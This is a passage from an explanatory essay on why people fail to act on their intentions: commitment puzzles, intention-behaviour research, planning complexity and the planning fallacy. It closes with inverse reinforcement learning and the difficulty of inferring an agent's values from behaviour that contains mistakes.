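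You can't get the million by planning to change your mind after you collect it, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin. Perhaps you should really mean to drink it, since you would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin can't affect that. You will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink.

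Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to. Evidence limits what they can believe, and their reasons for acting limit what they can intend. The million-dollar prize in his toxin puzzle is the wrong kind of reason because it rewards intending to drink the toxin, not drinking it.

Ana faces a small version of this problem on the sofa. She would enjoy her film more if she intended to run tomorrow, because she would feel less guilty. But enjoying the film tonight is no reason to run tomorrow. If she had no other reason to run, then on Kavka's view she could only tell herself that she will go. She does have other reasons, such as her health, so she can form the intention. Her friends would hear "I'll go tomorrow" in either case, so they couldn't tell from her words alone whether she intends to run.

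Kavka makes an exception for someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. She would have a reason to drink the toxin, so she could intend to drink it and win the money. He calls such people strange, but many people care at least a little about doing what they told themselves they would do.

### Ainslie's personal rules

Ainslie's hyperbolic curves explain why Ana might prefer the sofa when the moment comes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, people hold out by predicting their future choices from what they choose today, and by making personal rules about which choices count as lapses.

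Suppose that staying in on a Thursday is worth 50 to Ana immediately, that a run is worth 100 three days later, and that her *k* is 0.5 per day. If she considers tonight alone, the sofa wins by 50 to 40. But she may think that tonight decides what she will do on the next three Thursdays as well:

| Thursday | Value now of staying in | Value now of running |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 50 | 40 |
| In one week | 11.1 | 16.7 |
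| In two weeks | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| In three weeks | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Total | 71.7 | 74.9 |

Running is now the better option when Ana considers the four Thursdays together. If she discounted exponentially, grouping them would make no difference, because whichever option was better tonight would be better every week.

She would do better still by staying in tonight and running on the other three Thursdays, which is worth 84.9. She has a reason to run tonight only if she thinks staying in would make her less likely to run later. Running tonight leaves her 10 worse off, and running instead of staying in on all three later Thursdays would gain her 13.2. So running tonight is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of running on each of them by at least 76 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one evening. If she considers eleven later Thursdays instead of three, an increase of 37 points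 is enough.

Holton doubts that reasonable people have the beliefs this account requires. In his version, a smoker must believe that he will give up for good if he resists the next cigarette, and that he won't if he smokes it. But many smokers give up only after several attempts, so one lapse doesn't mean they will fail. Refusing the first cigarette may also be easier than refusing later ones. These are strong objections to the all-or-nothing version, but Ana doesn't have to be certain. Her choice tonight only has to change the odds enough, and what she does on one Thursday is some evidence about what she will do on the next.

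Rules like this also tempt people to make exceptions. Ana can excuse herself on her birthday without weakening the rule, since she has only one a year, but an exception for feeling tired would cover most Thursdays. What she does after missing a run may therefore depend on how she explains it to herself. If she blames a snowstorm, she still expects to run next week. If she thinks she broke her rule, she expects less of herself and has less reason to run next week. A friend who knew only that she had stayed home wouldn't know which explanation she had accepted.

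### How much of what people intend they do

Psychologists usually measure the intention-behaviour gap by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week", and later finding out what they did. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The reviews covered in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) give somewhat lower figures, from 0.40 to 0.48.

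These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has run every week for ten years probably intends to run next week, and she probably will, but she might do so from habit whatever she intended. To find out what intentions contribute, researchers have to change some people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Sheeran, combines 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour. For anyone hoping to persuade Ana to run, this result is more useful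 than the correlation because it shows what happens when someone's intentions change.

Conner and Norman point out that the effects in experiments are only 0.08 to 0.18 when expressed as correlations. It is misleading to compare these figures with the much larger ones from correlational studies, because the experimental figures describe the effect of receiving a treatment, and the treatments in Webb and Sheeran's review moved intentions by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. Behaviour moved 0.55 times as far as intentions did (0.36/0.66), which is about what one would expect if Sheeran's correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour.

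This calculation assumes that the treatments worked only by changing intentions, which is doubtful. A programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how to do it or remind them at a useful moment. If so, the change in intentions had less effect on behaviour than the 0.55 implies.

Averages like these also hide which way people depart from their intentions. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) combines ten studies of 3,899 people, sorted by whether they intended to exercise as much as public health guidelines recommend and whether they then did:

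| | Exercised enough | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

The paper gives the overall gap as 46% in one place and 48% in another. The lower figure matches the share of people who intended to exercise but didn't do enough (36 out of 78). Almost all the mismatches were of this kind, since only 2% of the sample exercised enough without intending to. If Ana says she doesn't intend to exercise, her friends can be fairly confident that she won't, because only about 9% of people without that intention exercised enough. If she says she does intend to, she is only slightly more likely than not to follow through.

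Those odds may still be too generous, because people who meant to exercise may remember doing more than they did. In one review that Conner and Norman discuss, intentions and people's sense of control over their behaviour together accounted for 26% of the variation in self-reported physical activity, but only 12% of the variation in objectively measured activity.

According to Conner and Norman, strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones, partly because they are more stable. In a study of cervical screening, intentions also predicted attendance better if researchers asked about anticipated regret before asking about intentions. Asking about regret afterwards did not have this effect, which suggests that thinking about regret helps only if it shapes the intention itself.

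Experience also makes intentions a better guide to behaviour, but only up to a point. People who have done something a few times have more realistic intentions about it, perhaps because they know what it involves. Once it becomes a habit, their intentions have less effect on whether they do it. So Ana's statement that she is going running should be the best guide to whether she goes when she has run often enough to know what it is like, but not so often that she goes without thinking.

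### Failing to start, getting derailed and stopping early

In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) examine how large the gap is and what keeps people from doing what they intend. If Ana is among the 36% who intended to exercise and did not, she may never have started because she forgot, let the time pass while finishing an email, or had second thoughts while looking for her shoes.

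Or she may start well and not give up running, but find that other things keep taking its place. She runs for two weeks, then her team gets a new deadline and she spends the third Thursday at her desk. Conner and Norman report that conflict between goals often, though not always, weakens the link between intentions and exercise. In one set of studies, people who prioritised one or two of the things they intended to do did more of those things without doing less of the others.

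She can also stop too early. Suppose she means to run every week until a race in June. By April she feels fit, decides she has done enough, and stops training. Her progress leads her to stop, so someone who had watched her run every week since January would be especially surprised.

A single measurement of whether Ana met the guidelines cannot distinguish these failures, but they lead to different predictions. If she keeps forgetting, a reminder might be enough. If new deadlines keep derailing her, a reminder will probably only make her aware of what she is missing.

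### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simple technique for carrying out intentions, which he calls implementation intentions. Ana could use it like this:

1. She starts with something she already intends to do, such as running every Thursday.
2. She picks a specific moment that she is sure to notice, such as closing her laptop at the end of the day.
3. She picks something she can do at that moment, such as putting on her running shoes.
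4. She links the two in a sentence, "If I close my laptop on Thursday, then I will put on my running shoes", and repeats it to herself a few times.

Someone who only intends to "run more" has to notice an opportunity and decide again each time. If she plans to run when she closes her laptop, closing it reminds her, and she has already decided to go. Such a plan should be most useful if she tends to forget, or to reconsider when she is tired.

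She can make similar plans for things that might derail her, such as "If someone asks me to stay late on Thursday, then I will say I have an appointment." To avoid stopping early, she could plan to sign up for another month whenever she thinks she is fit enough.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed 94 tests and found that if-then plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. A 2024 review of 642 tests found effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcomes, including thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. The older average is near the top of this range, so it is probably too high as a general estimate.

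The plans in the 2024 review worked better when they had an explicit if-then form and people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated. An if-then plan would therefore probably do little for Ana if she only says that she values her health. If she makes one and still never runs, her friends have a bit more reason to suspect that she doesn't really value it.

### Willpower and avoiding temptation

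Holton thinks an explanation of how people keep resolutions must also account for how hard it feels. If Ainslie's account were complete, Ana would run because she wanted the benefits of many runs more than she wanted the sofa, and once she saw this she would have nothing to struggle against. But keeping a resolution usually takes effort. People who control their emotions or attention against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. Holton concludes that willpower is a separate faculty that helps people keep their resolutions even when contrary desires are strong. The physical signs are better evidence of effort than of a separate faculty, because people can also strain to choose between two attractive options when they have made no resolution.

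For years, the best-known theory of this effort was ego depletion, the idea that willpower tires with use, like a muscle. In the original experiments, people who had just done one task requiring self-control gave up sooner on the next. The theory predicts that Ana is less likely to run after a day of being polite to difficult clients, because she has used up her self-control.

This theory has lost much of its support. Later research found that people held back in the same way when they only *expected* a demanding task, before they had used anything up. When researchers repeated the experiments with better protection against bias, the effect was small or absent, though some disagreement about methods continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes newer accounts on which self-control is a skill or set of skills that need not take effort. Ana may still be less likely to run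 after a hard day, but ordinary tiredness or a feeling that she has earned a rest could explain that equally well.

The evidence reviewed in the encyclopedia suggests that arranging one's life in advance and getting help from others may be more effective than resisting temptation when it arrives, which is how people tend to think of self-control. The people who are best at resisting temptation may have built habits that keep it from coming up often. The philosopher Matthew Haug uses psychological evidence to argue that people with a reputation for great self-control feel relatively little conflict, because they direct their attention in ways that keep competing desires from becoming strong enough to need resisting.

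If this is right, how hard Ana struggles on the sofa is a poor measure of her self-control. She might take her running clothes to work and go straight to the park, because she knows she tends to skip the run if she goes home first. On those Thursdays she may not feel tempted at all. A friend who wants to know whether she will run this week could learn more by asking where she plans to get changed than by asking how determined she is.

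## Failing to find or carry out a plan that works

Even if Ana has no conflicting values, judges it best to run and keeps her resolution, she can miss her run because she fails to find or carry out a plan that works. She may stop looking for a good time before it occurs to her that she could go in the morning. She may expect a report to take one hour when it will take three. She may have promised her brother the car she needs to get to the park. Or she may have a good plan but leave her running shoes at home.

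### Why good plans are hard to find

If Ana can run, rest or go to the gym each evening, she has nine possible schedules for two evenings and about 206 trillion (3³⁰) for 30 evenings. A computer that checked a million schedules every second would need more than six years to check them all. With *b* options at each of *n* steps, there are *b*ⁿ sequences, so every extra step multiplies the number by *b*.

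Ana's week is hard to plan because what she does on one evening affects the others. A hard run on Monday affects what she can do on Tuesday, so she has to consider the evenings together. The trillions of possible combinations wouldn't make planning hard on their own, because if the evenings were independent, she could pick the best activity for each one separately.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied planning in a very simple world made up only of conditions that are true or false, such as "the door is open". Each action requires certain conditions and changes others. The planner knows the starting conditions and exactly what every action does, and only has to find out whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal.

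Bylander proved that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete. As Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, this means that a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, and can efficiently translate every other problem solvable within such a memory limit into a planning problem. A fast method for planning would therefore give a fast method for all those problems. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, although Bylander noted that nobody had proved this.

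The result holds even if each action requires at most two conditions and changes at most two. Edelkamp and colleagues studied an even simpler case, in which each action depends on one condition and changes one. With six conditions, the world has only 64 possible states, yet they found a problem whose shortest solution takes 39 actions.

These results are about the hardest cases, and Ana can usually plan her Thursday without much trouble. Some kinds of planning are easy if any solution will do. For example, you can always rearrange stacks of toy blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. But finding the solution with the fewest moves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

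The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people often settle for a solution that is good enough. He used the term bounded rationality for making sensible choices with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. One way to do this is what he called satisficing, which means going through the options until one meets some standard and then stopping. The ideal agent of decision theory never has to stop early, because the theory assumes it already knows the expected utility of every option. To predict a bounded agent's choice, we need to know how it searches as well as what it values.

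### Looking too few steps ahead

Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. The first gives a reward of 3 immediately and nothing after that. The second gives rewards of −1, −1 and then 10.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | First path | Second path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | First |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | First |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Second |

An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the first path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the second. Both agents assign the same value to each payoff, and neither discounts the future. But an observer who assumed that both had looked to the end would conclude that the first agent cares less about later rewards. Looking one step further can also make the mistake of taking the first path look safer, since that path leads by 4 points after one step and by 5 after two.

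A present-biased agent might also take the first path. If it has no other discounting, it values the second path at −1 + 9β, which is less than 3 when β is below about 0.44. To tell the two agents apart, someone could tell them about the 10 at the end of the second path. The agent that looked only two steps ahead would switch to that path. The present-biased agent already knew about the 10 and would stay with the first.

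### How far ahead people look

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop thinking about a path once they come to a large loss. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost points. Volunteers had to plan two to eight moves, and eight moves allowed 256 possible sequences. Some moves lost 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

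In the group with losses of 140, participants could ignore everything behind a large loss without lowering their score, because an equally good route always avoided it. In the other two groups, ignoring it lowered their score, but they were no less likely to do so. A model in which people considered every sequence to the end matched 77% of choices. The best model, which matched 91%, assumed that people often stopped looking along a path after a large loss and were also drawn to boxes that had earned them many points before.

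Huys and colleagues found that people cut their planning short even after allowing for their dislike of losing, which made them weigh the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains. The amount of planning also mattered. In a three-move problem, participants would accept a loss to reach a bigger gain behind it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain, even though the points were worth as much to them in both cases.

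Choices reveal only part of how someone planned, since different trains of thought can lead to the same choice. Other experiments revealed more of the process by hiding each place's payoff until participants clicked on it. In one, participants guided a cartoon spider through three steps of a web and had to wait three seconds after each click. They mostly explored whichever path looked best so far, which was close to the ideal strategy for that web. On average, they scored 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random.

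Participants also changed their strategy to suit the problem. When the extreme payoffs were all at the ends of the paths, they looked past small early losses to find them. If the rules let them click anywhere, they tended to check the ends first. This is more flexible than the behaviour Huys and colleagues found. The results of earlier clicks stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them, which may have helped.

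Practice can deepen people's planning, as van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Over five sessions, 30 people played a larger version of noughts and crosses in which the aim is to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. By fitting a model to each player's moves, the researchers estimated that planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Players' ratings rose by 90 points, enough to win about 63% of games against their first-session selves. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points, and overlooking fewer features of the board accounted for 46. In a separate dataset, 1,000 users of a mobile app also planned more deeply and overlooked less with experience.

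When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more, which cancelled out the benefit.

The researchers mostly estimated planning depths of four to six moves, but they warn that people plan the later moves only loosely. Newcomers probably look less far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models them with a simpler, shallower search than the roughly five-move search it uses for experts.

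How far ahead a person plans can change with the problem, though. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each level, the model that best matched people's first attempts had a planning depth equal to the number of steps required. Someone who misses the 10 at the end of the second path might therefore find it if she had more reason to look ahead.

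### Underestimating how long things take

Searching thoroughly for a plan doesn't help much if the search relies on false beliefs. Ana might compare every free hour in her week and choose the best one for a run, but if she thinks her report will take an hour and it takes three, she will still be at her desk when she planned to run.

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a common mistake they called the planning fallacy. People believe that their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records. Only 30% finished by the date they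 had thought most likely, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

Even so, students who expected to take longer than others usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew about the bias could therefore have used the students' forecasts to make more accurate ones.

Buehler and colleagues also checked whether students believed their predictions. In a second study, students were 74% sure, on average, that they would finish a school project by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of the projects in time. Telling some students in advance that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference to the bias.

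In a third study, students thought aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. The students also tended to blame earlier delays on unusual circumstances. If Ana thinks her last report took three hours because the printer broke, she has no reason to expect the next one to take as long. In a fourth study, researchers had students connect their past experience to the new prediction, and the bias disappeared.

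According to *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, researchers have since found the same tendency in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Predictions may improve if people break a task into smaller parts or imagine someone else doing it.

Misjudging the work is probably only part of the problem. In the second study, many school projects had deadlines. The time students took correlated strongly with the deadline (0.82), but their predictions correlated with it only weakly (0.23). This suggests that many students left the work until the deadline was near. So if Ana's report is late, she may have underestimated the work, put off starting because of present bias, or both.

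### Plans that do not fit together

People can make planning easier by dividing it up. A ten-step plan with three options at each step has 59,049 possible sequences. Someone who picks a subgoal halfway and plans each half separately has only 486 to consider, 243 for each half. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan. The model predicted people's subgoals well in a large experiment.

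Plans that work separately may not work together. Ana washes her running clothes on Thursday morning, and they are still wet that evening when she plans to run. Comparing plans two at a time won't always reveal a clash. If she has five free hours on Saturday and three plans that take two hours each, any two of them fit, but all three together do not.

Bratman's requirement that plans be coherent doesn't protect Ana here, because it depends on what she believes. She may correctly believe that each plan would work on its own and never have considered them together. If so, she could sincerely promise to do all three things on Saturday, and her friends would have no reason to doubt any one promise.

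Bylander's hardest cases also depend on actions that undo what other actions achieved. If actions could only make conditions true, the shortest plan would never need more steps than there are conditions. The puzzle with six conditions can take 39 actions only because the solution keeps switching conditions between true and false. Even without such reversals, planning can be hard, since making one condition true may block a later action that needs it to be false.

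### Small errors over many steps

A good plan can still fail when Ana carries it out. Suppose the plan has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The whole plan then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

It would be hard to tell an agent that is 99% reliable at each step from one that is 99.9% reliable by watching them for a few steps. Over 100 steps, though, the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. The same arithmetic applies to a language model working through a long task.

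The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose Ana gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. Then only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and her chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works if she notices her mistakes while she can still fix them. She can turn back if she takes a wrong turn in the park, but if she has left her shoes at home, she may not find out until it is too late to fetch them.

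Leaving some of the planning until later also helps. According to *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, people plan about three or four movements ahead, and completing one frees them to plan another. Someone who plans as she goes can adjust the later steps to what has already happened. But this doesn't help with mistakes she can't undo, and it can leave her with no good options if an early step needed more thought.

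The formula is also too pessimistic when mistakes cluster. Suppose Ana gets 0.1% of steps wrong on nine days out of ten and 9.1% wrong on the tenth, when she has slept badly. Her average error rate is still 1%, but on a randomly chosen day she has about an 81% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

### When it is rational to stop planning

Thinking takes time and effort, so it can be rational to stop before finding the best plan. Suppose the agent with two paths has looked two steps ahead and prefers the first. It thinks there is a 10% chance that looking one step further would reveal something worth 5 more. Looking further would therefore gain 0.5 on average, so if the extra time and effort are as bad for the agent as losing 1, it should stop. If the better outcome is there, the agent misses it and does worse by its own values than it could have, even though it planned sensibly.

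If people plan in this way, they should think longer when thinking is more likely to help. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in about 12.5 million online games. The researchers used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve a player's chance of winning, compared with looking one move ahead. In ten-minute games, players took about 6.7 seconds longer, on average, when the estimated improvement was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit somewhat more closely.

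Players also spent longer on some positions where the move that looked best at first was the best. This makes sense if other moves looked nearly as good, because the players could not know in advance that thinking longer would leave their choice unchanged.

Chess suits this kind of test because the clock shows players how much of their limited time they use by thinking. In other settings, the effort of thinking is harder to measure, and one can make almost any bad plan look rational by assuming that a better one would have taken too much effort to find. The theory is informative only if researchers can measure this effort independently or predict how people will respond when it changes.

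The theory fits less well with Huys and colleagues' experiment, in which volunteers kept ignoring what might follow a large loss, even when they lost more by doing so. A defender could reply that this habit saves enough effort in the rest of life to be worth having, much as Bratman says about habits of not reconsidering. This is plausible, since the game was unfamiliar and the session lasted only an hour and a half, but it explains why people have the habit better than it justifies their choices in the game.

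The planning fallacy is harder to excuse as a way of saving effort. In a survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about two-thirds of their previous projects later than expected. Remembering how long the last report took would take Ana a few seconds and might save her Thursday run. An optimistic forecast might help her in other ways, for instance by getting her to start, but that benefit would have to outweigh the runs she misses because of it.

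## Inferring values from the behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes

Ana meant to go running on Thursday evening, but she underestimated how long her report would take and was still at her desk. A colleague who sees her there may conclude that she cares more about work than about her health. That would be reasonable if people always did what best served their values, but they don't, so he needs some idea of the mistakes Ana makes before he can tell what she values.

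### Revealed preference

In 1948, the economist Paul Samuelson set out a way to infer people's preferences from what they buy. If Ana buys soup when a sandwich costs the same, she reveals that she prefers soup. This assumes that she chooses rationally, and economists can partly check the assumption by looking for contradictions. If she buys the sandwich the next day at the same prices, no fixed ranking explains both choices, unless she likes the two equally.

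But a mistake can be consistent. If Ana wrongly believes that the soup is vegetarian, she may buy it every day and never contradict herself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that treating people as rational is often a good enough approximation, but warn against relying on it too much, because people who miss a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

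An observer could avoid the problem by describing what people do without inferring their values. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), copying observed behaviour works well when data is plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. Otherwise, the observer has to assume more about what produces the behaviour. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past sales are a poor guide to what people would buy under a lower tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. The economists found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

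Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the recommended routes by 16–24%.

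### Random slips and systematic mistakes

Most of these methods allow for some error. The standard noisy-choice model says that an agent picks option *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ·V(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ·V(*b*))

where V is how good an option is for the agent, the sum runs over all the options *b*, and λ is the agent's choice precision. Suppose a run is worth 1 more to Ana than an evening on the sofa. She runs on 50% of evenings if λ is 0, on 73% if λ is 1, and on 95% if λ is 3.

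An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer Ana's values from her behaviour. If she runs on 73% of evenings, the odds that she runs are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so λ times the difference in value must be about 1. The observer cannot tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weak one and chooses carefully. This does little harm, because *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong choice precision only rescales the inferred reward function. If the observer thinks λ is 2 when it is 1, he halves every difference in value but still ranks Ana's options correctly.

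This works only if Ana's choice precision is the same for all her choices. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a robot that learns from people's demonstrations and then requests extra ones to fill the gaps. People attend to different things in the two sets, so the robot estimates choice precision separately for each. Similarly, Ana might choose her food carefully but give little thought to how she spends her evenings, and an observer who assumed equal care would underestimate how much her evenings matter to her.

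It is also unclear what the randomness represents. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that the agent picks the best option every time but has reasons the observer can't see, such as a headache. Some computer scientists treat it as error. Both use the same formula, but on the economists' reading, Ana's evenings on the sofa are not failures. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decisions can look poor because the records lack something the doctor saw. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, it seems reasonable to suspect that the records are incomplete before suspecting that the doctor made a mistake.

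The noisy-choice model can give badly wrong estimates of an agent's values when mistakes are systematic. Ana's tedious form, for example, is worth 2 to her overall, but present bias makes it feel like −1 when the time comes. Suppose an observer thinks that 2 and −1 are equally likely to be its real value to her, and that λ is 1. The model assumes she is unbiased, so it predicts that she would leave the form undone on 12% of days if it were worth 2, and on 73% of days if it were worth −1. After three days without the form, the observer will favour −1 by about 230 to 1, and more data will make him more confident in this wrong value.

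*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Alice, Beth and the donut store

Evans and colleagues keep the noisy-choice formula but change how the agent works out the values that go into it. Their agent can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. It can also discount hyperbolically, as either a naive or a sophisticated agent. A program considers many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and calculates how probable each one is from how likely it would be to produce the observed actions.

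In their main example, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead, although the same chain has an identical store closer to where she started. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the closer store, and if she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting explains Alice's path, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a donut is worth 6 when she eats it and −4 one step later, when she feels ill. The café meal is worth 2 at first and 6 one step later, and her impatience, *k*, is 1 per step.

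| Where Alice is | Donut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.43 (closer store, 5 steps away) | 0.75 (9 steps away) |
| At the door of the farther store | 4.0 | 1.7 (3 steps away) |

Alice sets off for the café but gives in to temptation when she reaches a donut store on the way. If the café meal were worth three times as much to her, she would walk past the donuts (5.1 against 4), and if it were worth half as much, she would go straight to the closer donut store. Her path therefore suggests that she values the café more, but not enough to resist the donuts. The program reaches the same conclusion, unless Alice acts very randomly.

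Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting store. The program can explain this by attributing to her Alice's values and the foresight that Alice lacks. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may just have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. The 120 participants who knew that the agent usually went to the café thought temptation best explained both paths. Another 71, who knew nothing about the agent, wrote their own explanations and gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked those two explanations above temptation, because temptation explains these paths only for a narrow range of values.

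In the last experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 27 participants (54%) agreed that it did. A version of the program without time-inconsistent agents inferred a preference for donuts. The participants' answers show that many people do more than count choices, but the majority was narrow. Agreement with people also can't show that the program is right, because nobody knows what a figure on a grid really prefers. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard.

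### Any behaviour fits any values

The program could separate Alice's values from her mistakes because its designers had decided which mistakes she might make. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about an agent's values without knowing which mistakes the agent might make.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner includes everything that turns values into behaviour, including the agent's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's policy π, so p(*R*) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and so can predict what the agent will do in every situation. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

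Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving exercise, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated to it.

Three of the possible explanations are especially simple. The table sets them beside an ordinary one.

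| Planner | Reward function | How to help Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing whatever she is doing |
| Indifferent: does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing helps or harms her |
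| Ordinary: present-biased and a bit forgetful | Higher for being healthy and for doing good work | Remind her on Thursday |

All four explain everything Ana does, from staying on the sofa to telling her friends that she ought to run.

A perfectly rational agent's behaviour can also fit more than one set of values. Someone who walks through a park every morning may like the park or may want to get to work quickly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that even a fully known policy never determines a unique reward function, whatever model of behaviour the observer assumes. But if the walker's office moves, her new route may show which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a noisily rational agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards up to a constant. This method fails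 when the observer doesn't know the agent's planner, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour in both environments.

This ignorance can lead anyone who wants to help to choose badly. Suppose a helper has to drive Ana either to the park or home, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the helper picks the wrong one, Ana is 2 worse off than she could have been. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result: whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

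### Why simplicity does not help

A natural reply is that these explanations are absurd and that an observer should prefer simpler ones. This is how scientists usually deal with the fact that endless theories fit any set of data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here:

1. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana also produce her policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So they can't be much simpler than the policy.
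3. Given a program for her policy, a few extra lines are enough to produce the perfect, perverse or indifferent explanation.
4. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour could be.
5. A reasonable explanation is more complex, because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

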